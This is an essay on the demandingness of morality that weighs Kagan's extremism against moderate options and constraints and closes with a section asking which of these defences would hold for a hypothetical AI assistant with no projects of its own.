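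Making one person's suffering vivid can lead people to give more, but it does not make them impartial, because attention to that person may crowd out everyone else. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave about twice as much to help a named hungry girl as to a campaign that described the same problem with statistics. They also found that adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced what people gave.

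Kagan could answer that this experiment made only one belief vivid, while his claim is about what would happen if all our beliefs were. But then your beliefs about your own loss must be vivid too. Suppose you can save two strangers only by dying, and you imagine your own death and your family's grief in as much detail as their deaths and their families' grief. It isn't obvious that you would sacrifice yourself. A torturer knows vividly what his victim feels, and it doesn't stop him. Indifference to others may therefore not be due entirely to a lack of imagination, and some of our bias may survive however vivid our beliefs are.

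An extremist may concede this and deny that it matters. A requirement has to be able to move us, but nobody thinks it has to move us without a struggle. People have died for strangers, so humans are capable of such motives. To resist this argument, the moderate would have to say that each person's duties depend on what that person can bring himself to do. But then generous people would have heavier duties than selfish ones. Finlay mentions Zell Kravinsky, an American philanthropist who gave away most of his fortune and donated a kidney to a stranger. On this view, Kravinsky might have had a duty to give the kidney while a selfish neighbour had none, whereas most moderates think that neither had such a duty.

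Another problem with Kagan's condition is that nobody can hold a vivid belief about each of several hundred million poor people. Someone who could would not be a human being with human powers of attention, so a defender of Scheffler's Ideal of Humanity can deny that such a person's motives determine what we must do. The comparison with prudence doesn't help Kagan here, because the man with the tablets only has to imagine one illness.

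### Does fit support constraints?

The argument from overridingness can only remove requirements. According to the argument, if people lack decisive reason to do what morality supposedly demands, then morality does not demand it. This is how the argument produces options, but it may remove constraints too. If you will die unless you kill an innocent person, and you have sufficient reason to save your life, overridingness implies that the killing is not wrong. The moderate has to say that your reason not to kill is decisive even then, and the argument does not help her explain why.

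The negative argument has the same difficulty. Eriksson (1991), discussing Kagan's book, says the moderate needs to justify the ban on harming to avoid a form of minimalism. If people's bias toward their own interests is too strong for them to have a duty to pay a million dollars to save a stranger, it may also be too strong for them to have a duty not to kill one for the same sum. Vividness doesn't separate the two cases either, because if imagining the victim's death clearly enough would keep you from murdering him, imagining the other stranger's death just as clearly should make you pay to save him.

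Scheffler's Ideal of Humanity gives constraints a little more support. Prohibitions are relatively easy to live with, because you can obey the bans on killing, theft and lying all at once, even while asleep, whereas the duty to promote the good is never finished. Most people also feel horror at the thought of killing. But these facts show only that constraints are compatible with a good human life. A morality that allowed Jim either to shoot one prisoner or to refuse would be compatible with it too.

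Potential victims also need security, and a strict public rule would provide it. But, like Myers's fair terms, such a rule might allow someone to kill one person to stop two other killings.

In some cases human nature even counts against constraints. Suppose a mother can get a heart for her dying daughter only by arranging a stranger's death. Many parents would find it harder to let their child die than to give away their savings. If morality must not require what people can hardly bring themselves to do, this mother has one of the best possible excuses for killing. But moderates believe she must not kill the stranger, and their reason is what she would be doing to him, not how easily she could accept the prohibition.

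## Do common-sense judgements need a theory behind them?

Most people, if asked why the mother may not arrange a stranger's death, would say that it would be murder and see no need to add anything. They would be just as brief in defending a family holiday paid for with their own money. Philosophers usually want a fuller justification, but a moderate may wonder whether she has to give one.

Kagan thought that common-sense judgements need a theory behind them. In 1984 he complained that most moral philosophers introduce options without any defence, and he dismissed defences that rest on intuitions alone as "intuition mongering". An intuition is how a case strikes us before we reason about it, and we can have one without believing it. In *Thinking about Cases* (2001), Kagan calls it at best something like a disposition to believe. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows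 that it is straight. In the same way, a holiday may seem permissible to an extremist who believes that it isn't.

### What Kagan asks for

The demand for something more than intuition could mean several things, and some are much harder to supply than others.

| What the moderate owes | What it involves | How she might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Her principles are consistent with one another and with her firm judgements | She defends the holiday in a way that would also excuse leaving the child in the pond |
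| Explanation | Her principles identify the features that make acts right or wrong | She allows the holiday and forbids killing the uncle, but cannot say what the difference is |
| Derivation | Something deeper, which does not already contain options or constraints, shows why those features matter | She says that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but not why |

Kagan sometimes asks only for coherence. Heyd ended his book by doubting that rational argument could resolve basic disagreements in moral outlook, and Kagan answered that we can at least ask Heyd to paint a coherent picture. But in the same article Kagan said that we must search for "deeper foundations". He also thought it reasonable for Scheffler to hold that every important feature of a moral view needs a principled motivation.

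John Rawls proposed *reflective equilibrium*, a method that aims at coherence and explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, we start with judgements made in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, then consider general principles that might accommodate them. In *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Voorhoeve describes working back and forth between the judgements and principles, revising either, until they are consistent and some support or best explain others.

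A moderate can get quite far by this method. Suppose she accepts a constraint against killing and a permission that has weight, like Hurka and Shubert's, and holds that the permission has no force against the constraint. Her principles are then consistent, and they explain why she may keep $10,000 while a stranger dies but may not kill her uncle for the same sum. She may still not have derived these principles from a deeper theory.

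Not every principle can be derived from a deeper one, since derivations have to start somewhere. Kagan therefore needs a reason for thinking that options and constraints, in particular, cannot be starting points. He might say that they are exceptions to a rule and that exceptions need explaining, as when a man agrees that all members of a club must pay their subscriptions but says that he need not pay his. But an option looks like an exception only if we already take the standing reason to promote the good as the rule. A moderate may think that the duty to help and the freedom to lead her own life are equally fundamental, and that each limits the other.

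### Basic duties and basic permissions

Ross's 1930 list of duties includes keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and not harming people, and the duty to do good is just one entry. He held that each duty is self-evident to a mature person who has considered it carefully, and so needs no proof, but that it is never self-evident which duty prevails in a particular case. He knew his list was less tidy than utilitarianism, but he thought it more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. By the facts he meant the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people, which he compared to the sense perceptions scientists rely on.

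Ross had no place for options, but Thomas Hurka treats these permissions in much the same spirit. If it is basic that people may give their own good some extra weight, the permission does not need a further ground, though one would be welcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers think a ground is essential, while others think it is at best a useful addition. Kagan assumes that departures from a duty to promote the good are unacceptable without further justification, which the encyclopedia describes as perhaps controversial.

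This position predicts the trouble moderates have had in finding a ground for the permission. If the permission is basic, any proposed ground will either restate it or be something different that supports too much or too little. But we would expect the same trouble if there were no such permission, so the failures are not evidence for either view.

A basic principle needs no argument in its favour, but arguments can still count against it. If constraints are basic, the moderate can dismiss the complaint that nobody has shown why they matter. She still has to answer the charge that it is irrational to forbid a killing that would prevent two others, because that is an objection to constraints and not just a request to justify them. The uncle case is also an objection, and anyone who takes a permission to be basic has to state it so that it doesn't cover murder.

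The details are also hard to justify by intuition alone. Plausibly, we simply see that people may sometimes favour themselves, but nobody simply sees that they may count their own interests ten times as heavily as other people's. If one moderate thinks that well-off people must give away 2% of their income and another thinks 30%, they cannot settle the matter by pointing to a basic permission they both accept. Moreover, many thoughtful, educated people once found it self-evident that a man could own slaves. Ross's followers therefore need some way to tell whether a judgement is a real insight or just a comfortable habit of thought.

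### Cases as evidence

Frances Kamm puts less trust in general principles than Ross did and more in judgements about cases. In *Intricate Ethics*, as quoted in *Off Her Trolley?* (Norcross 2008), she tells readers to consider as many of their own judgements about cases as prove necessary, and not to dismiss some as errors because they conflict with a simple principle that fits the others. Readers should then look for a principle that accounts for all of the judgements, which may be one they had never thought of. Kamm arrived at her two features of letting die in this way.

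Kamm doesn't think that fitting the cases is enough. She holds that we must then consider the principle by itself, to see whether it expresses some plausible value or conception of persons, and she appeals to inviolability to meet this requirement. So she agrees with Kagan that a principle needs a rationale, but when we cannot find one, Kagan begins to suspect the judgements while Kamm keeps looking. Kamm's attitude has respectable precedents. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept their observations, looked for another planet and found Neptune.

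Kagan examined this analogy between intuition and observation in 2001. *Motivating the Problem* (2007), a handout for a philosophy seminar, sets out his argument in steps. He thought two things justify our trust in observation. We are strongly inclined to believe what we observe, and we can fit most of it into an attractive theory of the world that endorses it as correct. We are just as inclined to believe our judgements about cases. But a theory that endorsed these judgements would have to explain how morality could have the features they imply, not just sort the judgements into patterns. Kagan believed he had shown in *The Limits of Morality* that no plausible theory does this for most of them. He concluded that we have some reason to think they are unreliable.

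This argument is only as strong as the earlier book. Anyone who thinks authority over one's own body explains constraints reasonably well will not accept the argument's main premise. The argument also sets a high standard. Newton described how masses attract one another but could not explain why, and nobody took this as a reason to doubt that apples fall. Kagan could fairly reply that Newton had an exact law, whereas moderates have only a rough one.

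His objection to the priority that philosophers give to cases is stronger. When you judge an imaginary surgeon, you are judging a *kind* of act, much as you do when you consider a principle, rather than observing a particular event. So it is hard to see why that judgement should automatically defeat the general thought that fewer killings are better than more. But a moderate can give up the automatic priority and still count the judgement as evidence.

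Kagan also thought that people disagree widely about cases and that their answers fall into distinct patterns. We cannot dismiss one side as we might dismiss the colour-blind, because each side may respond to features that the other misses. Later evidence supports him on some cases. Awad and colleagues (2020) put trolley cases to 70,000 volunteers in 42 countries. On average across the countries, 81% accepted switching the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, but only 51% accepted pushing a man in front of it to save the five.

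In *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics?* (2015), Elizabeth Harman replies that surveys of this kind miss the point, because a philosopher who argues from a case takes as her premise that the act is wrong, not that everybody thinks so. This is correct, but if half the people who consider the act disagree with the philosopher, she has some reason to be less sure of her premise. She has no such reason in the button case, since almost nobody thinks you may leave the button alone.

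### The extremist's own intuitions

Moderates can also reply that Kagan relies on intuition himself. He supports the standing reason to promote the good with cases like the button, the boat and the pond. When he rejected Heyd's minimal morality in 1984, he said that *surely* he must save a life when doing so requires no sacrifice, without giving a foundation for this claim. If our judgements about cases can establish that reason, they ought to be able to establish options too.

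Kagan can answer that he is only borrowing a premise from the moderate. But that would show at most that her beliefs conflict, and she could choose which to give up. Kagan also claims that we really must do the best act not otherwise forbidden, which requires the standing reason to exist. If nobody may rely on intuition, we are left with no duty to press the button, as the minimalist holds.

Kagan could say instead that some intuitions deserve more trust than others. Almost everyone accepts the standing reason, which is very general and explains many verdicts. That is a fair answer, but it replaces the demand for foundations with a comparison of evidence. The belief in options does quite well in that comparison, since it is also widely held and fairly general.

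Extremism also goes beyond the standing reason to promote the good by claiming that no sacrifice is ever great enough to release us from it. That claim is not intuitive. Kagan supports it by arguing that every proposed ground for release fails, which is enough only if the moderate has the burden of proof. If we may believe what seems true until we have a reason to doubt it, the extremist has to show that something is wrong with the moderate's judgements.

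### Sedans and envelopes

We condemn the man who leaves the child in the pond but not the man who ignores famine, and Peter Singer can find no morally important difference between them. Unger (1996), who agrees with Singer, made the comparison harsher in *Living High and Letting Die*. In one case, you come upon a man who will lose his badly injured leg unless you drive him to hospital, but his blood will ruin the seats of your vintage car, which will cost more than $5,000 to replace. In another, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100, which will save more than thirty children, and you throw the letter away. Most people are appalled by the driver who refuses to help but not by the person who throws the letter away, although the donation would take less than a fiftieth of the money and save more than thirty lives instead of one leg.

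Unger explained the difference partly by how conspicuous each need is and partly by our thought that countless other children will die whatever we do. *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* calls such explanations "devastating" for testing moral theories by our responses to cases, because they trace those responses to things that obviously don't matter morally. Many of Unger's reports concern his own students, so they are not controlled experiments.

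A moderate can agree that conspicuousness doesn't matter and still deny that it accounts for the whole difference, because the injured man is a single emergency, while another letter will arrive next week. There is also some evidence that ordinary judgements of duty are less crude than Unger's explanation suggests. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann (2013) ran five experiments on whether people feel less obliged to help someone who is far away. They separated distance from things that usually accompany it, such as how effective the help would be and whether helper and victim belong to the same group, and found that distance by itself made no difference. This supports Singer's view that distance is irrelevant, but it also suggests that most people already agree with him.

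Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have offered an evolutionary reason to distrust some common-sense judgements. Our ancestors lived in small groups and dealt with one another face to face, so we may recoil from pushing a man off a bridge because evolution gave us an aversion to that sort of violence. They infer that we should discount our reactions to "up-close-and-personal" cases. *Famine, Affluence and Intuitions* (2019) objects that this argument proves too much. The urge to save a drowning child in front of you is just as personal and just as likely to have evolved, whereas the thought that you need not donate to famine relief abroad is too recent to have evolved. The argument therefore implies that we should discount the urge to save the child and trust the thought that we need not donate.

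Singer could fall back on the abstract principle that everyone's good matters equally, which there is no obvious reason for evolution to have instilled in us. But accepting that principle because it seems evident still relies on intuition, and Kagan's remarks about kinds of act make it hard to say why general doubts about intuitions should not apply to intuitions about principles.

### Judging our own obligations

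Berkey (2016), in *The Demandingness of Morality*, attacks a narrower set of judgements. He distinguishes moderate *principles*, such as one that lets people give special weight to their own projects, from moderate *demands*, which let well-off people, in the world as it is, live more or less as they already do. Berkey allows that reflective equilibrium can support moderate principles. He thinks moderate demands are much harder to support, and argues that Scheffler and Richard Miller defend them only by appealing to intuitions that we have strong grounds to think unreliable.

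Miller's principle, from a 2004 article, sounds moderate but can conflict with common-sense judgements. He holds that your concern for people in need should be strong enough that any greater concern would significantly risk making your own life worse, provided you meet your other responsibilities, and that it need not be stronger. Suppose that you earn $120,000 and that your neighbour, who earns $80,000, has a life as good as yours. You could probably learn to live as he does without being any worse off, so the principle seems to require you to give something like $40,000 a year. If you reply that this can't be right because ordinary people do nothing wrong by keeping the money, you are defending the principle's moderate demands with the judgement that the principle was supposed to justify.

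In his dissertation, Berkey requires moderates to argue for their principles without citing the fact that those principles give the verdicts they already accept. This is too strict as a general rule, since everyone tests principles against cases. Singer's principle, for example, would lose the support it gets from the pond case. The rule is more reasonable for judgements about our own money, which are the ones we have the strongest motive to get wrong. Garrett Cullity limits the duty to aid by appealing to fairness, understood as appropriate impartiality. Newey (2015) objects that this idea is very vague, and that psychologists have found self-serving bias especially likely to affect our judgements when we are applying vague ideas. *Aid and Bias* complains that philosophers who write about such questions rarely do more than mention this research in passing.

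Some of the moderate's beliefs are more open to the suspicion of bias than others. A nephew who stands to inherit would be richer without the ban on killing for an inheritance. Some options don't look self-serving either. Someone on a waiting list can desperately want a kidney without thinking that each healthy stranger who keeps two is wronging her. A well-off person's confidence that he already gives enough deserves the most suspicion.

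### Two experiments

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron devised a test of judgements about doing and allowing harm in 1991. In it, John will play Ivan, a much better tennis player, in a tournament final. He knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, and at dinner the night before he plans to recommend a salad dressing that contains it. In one version he recommends the dressing, while in the other Ivan orders it before John can speak, and John keeps quiet. John's plan is the same in both, so the pair resembles the Smith and Jones cases, with a milder harm.

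In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people, using a design they had registered in advance. People rated John's behaviour as more immoral when he recommended the dressing, by 0.45 to 0.47 of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who read that version judged him more harshly than the average reader of the other version did. So people seem to distinguish doing harm from allowing it even when the motive is equally bad, although Rachels expected no difference in such cases.

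But the participants also thought that John intended the harm more, and caused it more, when he spoke. They may not have seen the two versions as otherwise alike, or their disapproval may have affected how they described what he did. The ratings also measure how bad John's behaviour seems, whereas the moderate's claim, as Quinn pointed out, is about how hard it would be to justify. And the experiment cannot show whether people are right to draw the distinction, however many do.

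Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the stability of such judgements in 2012. They gave pairs of cases in different orders to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Some pairs contrasted acting with omitting, and others contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect. The order affected the philosophers' ratings about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

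A judgement that depends on which case someone read first is poor evidence. This is a problem for Ross, who trusts the judgements of thoughtful, educated people, and for Kamm, who draws principles from comparisons between closely similar cases. The order effect doesn't show that people change their minds about whether a surgeon may kill his visitor, because an average rating can shift without anyone moving from "wrong" to "permissible". It also doesn't favour the extremist who prefers to argue from general principles, because the order of the cases changed people's views about those too.

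## Which defences hold for an agent with no projects of its own, such as an AI system?

Almost all the cases that moderates and extremists debate involve human beings, who have families, get tired and can die. Imagining an agent without these features can show which defences of moderate morality depend on them. Suppose an AI system, called the assistant, can plan, write, move money and operate machines. It does not tire or suffer, has no projects of its own, and loses nothing by helping. Many people already think of machines this way. According to Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines*, an army arguably does nothing wrong if it destroys robots in war, because a robot has no life to lose and no "personal plans to sacrifice".

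The assistant could still wear out while helping someone. But that loss would fall on the people it could no longer help, and an extremist already counts it when she ranks outcomes. The description doesn't specify whether the assistant has *moral status*, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. The answer affects mainly the defences that appeal to rights.

The philosophers who devised the defences in the table had human beings in mind. The last column extends their arguments to the assistant, so it contains inferences, not views that Scheffler, Mulgan or the others have expressed.

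| Defence | What the agent must have | What the people affected must have | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying the standing reason to promote the good | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular | A few options, because the denial concerns reasons and not the agent |
| Cost to the agent | Something to lose | Nothing in particular | No options, because there is no cost to set against the good it could do |
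| Projects and commitments | Projects it cares about | Nothing in particular | No options, because helping never takes it away from anything |
| Fit with a human life | A life that heavy demands would disrupt | Nothing in particular | No options, because it can help constantly without disruption |
| A life of one's own to lead | For options, such a life | For constraints, such lives | Constraints only, because the victim's life is not the assistant's to dispose of |
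| Rights and authority over one's body | For options, rights | For constraints, rights | Constraints, and perhaps a few options if the assistant has rights |
| Mulgan's realm of reciprocity | Goals, and a place in the community | A place in the same community | Unclear, because an agent without goals does not belong to the realm |
| Basic principles, as in Ross | For options, a good of its own | For constraints, the capacity to be harmed | Constraints only, because a duty not to harm binds anything that can have duties |

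### Can an agent with nothing to lose have options?

Views that weigh the agent's sacrifice against the duty to promote the good always require helping when the agent sacrifices nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The assistant is always in that position, so every choice it makes is like the button case. Scheffler's prerogative multiplies the agent's own gain, but the assistant gains nothing by doing less, so the result is 0 however large the multiplier. If the assistant could do five units of good for a stranger by working through the night, it may stop only if 5 ≤ 0, so it must keep working.

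The other defences that depend on human limits fail in much the same way. Rule-consequentialism lets people keep much of their money partly because they would often ignore a more demanding rule. Designers could make every copy of the assistant obey such a rule, so the best rules for machines would probably be much more demanding than those for people.

Some philosophers count more than ordinary losses as costs, and according to the Encyclopedia these may include a limit on your freedom to decide the main course of your life. Suppose two careers would suit you equally well and one would benefit others slightly more. On this view, you may still choose the other, because the choice of a career is up to you. This could give options even to an AI system that could not feel pain, if it had ends of its own, but the assistant has no course of life to decide.

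Garrett Cullity's argument for options, also reported in the Encyclopedia, does not rely on the size of the sacrifice. If you give $1,000 to poor people, they may spend some of it on pleasures. Cullity thinks you cannot have a duty to help others do what would be wrong for you. So if they are permitted to spend money on themselves, you must be too. Richard Arneson replied that their pleasure is good even if they get it wrongly, and that they will get more from the money than you would. Even if Cullity is right, the assistant has no pleasures to buy, so the permission is useless to it.

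Denying the standing reason gives a different result. A moderate may recognise only a duty to meet serious needs when this takes little sacrifice. The assistant would then have to meet every serious need it could, without ever reaching a ceiling on its total sacrifice. But it could stand idle rather than make a stranger's lunch slightly nicer, so a few options survive, though not very attractive ones. It seems natural to say that a person need not bother about a stranger's lunch, but much odder to say it of a machine that has nothing else to do and finds nothing a bother. This suggests that the small burden on the person explained at least part of our original reaction.

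Rights are another possible source of options. In *What We Owe to Ourselves*, Muñoz rejects the idea that options come from self-interest. He compares our power to waive our own rights to the legal power to make a will or a contract, which lets us decide matters within our own sphere. An AI system with rights over its hardware could refuse to lend it to cancer researchers, even if lending it would not make the system worse off. But Muñoz thinks rights block moral demands only within reasonable limits, and in the case of the child drowning in a pond, those limits seem to depend on how much the rescuer would lose. If your right to your shoes doesn't justify refusing to help because the shoes matter so little, the rights of an AI system with no projects to lose should almost never justify refusing.

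### Constraints without options

Suppose the surgeon with five dying patients is a machine. The healthy visitor has the same complaint against it as against a human surgeon, because he has a life of his own and rights over his body whether or not the surgeon has projects, feels horror at killing or could go to prison. The machine must therefore leave him alone, but it must also spend every hour it can on the patients, or on whoever needs it more, which is Ross's position.

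Not every account of constraints extends to such an agent, however. Some philosophers explain constraints by the agent's relation to her own actions. Scheffler, for example, thought that anyone who holds herself to a moral requirement must accept special responsibility for regulating her own conduct. It is unclear whether an AI system holds itself to anything or merely follows its design. Accounts that explain constraints by facts about the victim avoid this question.

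Defences based on the victim's authority over his own life also give a clearer answer when there are many copies of the same system. Suppose one copy can stop two others from each killing someone, but only by killing a bystander. If the constraint told each agent to minimise its own killings, we would first have to decide whether the three copies are one agent or three. If the constraint protects the bystander's authority over his own life, we need not decide, because no copy has the right to kill him.

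But it may be harder to say when a machine does harm rather than allowing it. On McMahan's test, the doctor who unplugs one patient to save five others merely allows a death, because he supplied the respirator himself. A hospital's control system has supplied nothing, so if we judge it by its own contribution, it resembles the enemy who sneaks in and pulls the plug. If we treat it as acting for the hospital, it resembles the doctor. The second reading seems better, but it means we cannot tell whether the system kills or lets die without knowing whom it works for.

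Some writers on machine ethics have reached conclusions close to Ross's. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, distinguish the ethics of using robots from "Ethics for Robots", the principles that the systems themselves ought to follow. By contrast, Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics. He uses a case about autonomous vehicles, and raises the problem of moral conflict when he evaluates a deontological alternative. Consequentialism is easier to accept for machines than for people, because nobody can complain that it demands too much of the assistant. But the complaint that it permits too much is just as strong, since killing the visitor for his organs would harm him as much if a machine did it.

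In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) affirms two moral principles that we must weigh against each other, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one. If principles like these apply to agents simply as agents, they would apply to an AI assistant too. They broadly resemble Ross's theory, because neither is a permission to favour oneself.

A moderate can consistently hold that extremism is roughly true of the assistant but not of people, because people have lives to lead. Extremists sometimes describe options as an indulgence that we grant ourselves, but the moderate grants them to all agents with lives to lead, and only to them, whether or not they are human.

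### Does the uncle problem disappear?

An inheritance would be worth nothing to an assistant acting on its own account, so no multiplier on its interests could permit it to kill the rich uncle. The assistant also does not have to explain, as the moderate does, why a cost to the agent should count against the duty to aid but not against the duty not to kill.

The problem returns if the assistant works for the nephew and gives his interests extra weight. Killing the uncle still gains the nephew 1 unit and loses the uncle 500, so a multiplier of 500 again permits it. One might object that a prerogative belongs only to the person whose interests are at stake. The Encyclopedia partly supports this, since someone who can save either you or two strangers must save the strangers. But it adds that the losses that matter may include losses to people close to the agent, and designers could easily build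 a system that treats its owner as close to it. Such a system needs a constraint against harming as much as the nephew does.

If the assistant has no owner to favour, only Kagan's direct attack on constraints, and on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, remains. The assistant's case also shows a weakness in one reply to Rachels, the multiplicative rule. That rule starts from 100 for a death and subtracts the agent's excuse, which is first multiplied by 0.1 if the agent did the harm. The assistant has no excuse to subtract, so killing a man and letting him die both score 100. If the distinction between doing and allowing harm mattered only by limiting what a cost to the agent can excuse, it would not matter for the assistant.

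The moderate can repair the rule by applying the discount to every justification, including the good an act does for others. Suppose that saving five lives is worth 500. A machine that lets one man die because it is saving five others has enough justification, since 500 exceeds the 100 required. If it kills him to save the five, the discount reduces the 500 to 50, which is not enough. Kamm's trolley case supports the repair, because the bystander who may not turn the trolley from five people towards five others loses nothing either way. But the moderate still has to justify the 0.1 multiplier, and can no longer say that we need the distinction to make options tolerable.

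### Latitude that is not an option

The assistant would often be right to do something other than the most good. Suppose a family asks it to book a holiday. Spending the hour raising money for famine relief would do more good, but the family is paying for the assistant's time, and using that time for something else would be a little like embezzling from an employer for a good cause. A constraint explains this, and it leaves the assistant no choice about whether to book the holiday. Any option here belongs to the family, who may release the assistant for charitable work if they like.

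The family's claim also has limits. If the assistant learns while comparing flights that a child nearby is drowning, it should call for help, just as someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café should break that promise to save a life. An assistant that worked for nobody would not have this reason to do less than the best.

Limiting an agent to a role can also be justified on the grounds that agents do more good when they specialise. Henry Sidgwick and other consequentialists argued that people usually do the most good by looking after those they know best, because they know much less about what will help distant strangers. This argument is weaker for a system that knows a great deal about distant strangers. Even where it holds, it only supports doing the best act and gives no one permission to choose a worse one. Likewise, an assistant that may pick either of two equally good acts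 does not have an option in the relevant sense, because neither act is worse than the other.

The people an AI system helps also have a say in what it does. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that must not harm humans or let them come to harm. Robohub objects that such rules suit a care robot only if its main goal is to keep an elderly person safe, because people need the freedom to harm themselves. If an elderly man wants to walk to the shop alone and may well fall, an AI assistant must not lock the door, even if locking it would have the best outcome.

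Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, gives a similar example: a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. Bales thinks this can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. Respect for people's choices may therefore leave the assistant with little to do on some days. This differs from time off because the assistant did not choose it and is not permitted to extend it.

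### Do present systems have interests?

Bales (2024) assumed that AI systems lacked moral status and thought they arguably lacked desires too. Schwitzgebel (2025), however, in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, doubts that philosophers and scientists will agree within twenty years on what gives a being moral standing or how to detect it in a machine.

According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), a system need not be sentient to have a conception of the good, which is the capacity that John Rawls thought people use to decide what to pursue in life. A critic may answer that only sentient beings have welfare, so a system has no more a good of its own than a spreadsheet does. *Artificial Persons* replies that a political theory meant for citizens with different philosophies may not assume that welfare requires sentience. This is a reasonable point about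 politics, but it doesn't show that any system has welfare. The paper also mentions an altruist devoted to easing other people's suffering who cares nothing for how his own life feels. If an AI system resembled him, we might say that it had a project. But that project would not give it the option of doing less good, since a project of doing the most good cannot excuse anyone from doing it.

Designers could try to give a system ends of another kind. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a sample "constitution", a written set of principles for an AI system, which draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The constitution places each agent's good in performing its role excellently, and one of its articles calls for self-respect and the refusal of degradation. Writing that a system has such a good does not give it one, but a system that did have one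 could lose something by doing degrading work, which would give the appeal to cost a basis.

Behaviour is hard to interpret as well. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposed testing whether artificial agents keep helping when help becomes more costly, and applied the test to agents that had learned by trial and error to respond to changes in cost. The paper warned that an agent which seemed not to mind the cost might simply be inflexible, and that its helping would have to be compared with some morally neutral behaviour. Responding to cost would not show that an agent has interests either, because a cost in such an experiment is a number that affects learning, and an agent can respond to it without being worse off in any way that matters morally.

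### Is it right to build such an agent?

Even if the assistant would have no right to refuse, creating it may be wrong. Bales discusses AI servants that have moral status, enjoy serving us and want nothing else. He argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, because all their desires would derive from someone else's and because we would have made them for our own purposes. He also briefly considers systems closer to the assistant, which desire to promote the good. He thinks their autonomy would suffer too, and that there is something wrong in creating beings to be "mere hammers in the hands of morality".

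In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot butler that would gladly die to prevent a 1% chance of its owner's death. They argue that a system that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being should appreciate its own value, and should have time to explore and perhaps change the values it starts with. Schwitzgebel adds that a soldier who dies to save a child is probably admirable, but that it would be a mistake to die to save a child's left hand. Moderates usually defend only an option to refuse such a trade, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks the soldier should refuse it.

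In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends building robots that want to serve. Schwitzgebel reports that Petersen compares them to a person who is content to wash dishes for a living, and answers that such a person keeps interests of his own and will leave if the job becomes bad. A defender might add that the servant would not otherwise exist, so creating it does not make it worse off. Bales replies with Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, and who act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life.

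Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably welcome a world full of delighted servants. The ban on creating them is therefore another constraint, and Kagan would ask why we should respect it when breaking it would do more good. Bales claims only a pro tanto reason against creating them, and Schwitzgebel would allow an exception if creating them were the only way to save humanity.

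Schwitzgebel's alternative is to build systems that clearly lack whatever gives a being moral standing, and he and Garza advise against building any whose standing is unclear. The assistant would be acceptable on these terms only if we could be sure that it lacked moral standing. If designers built one without being sure, we would not know whether it had rights over itself, or whether those rights would ever entitle it to refuse.
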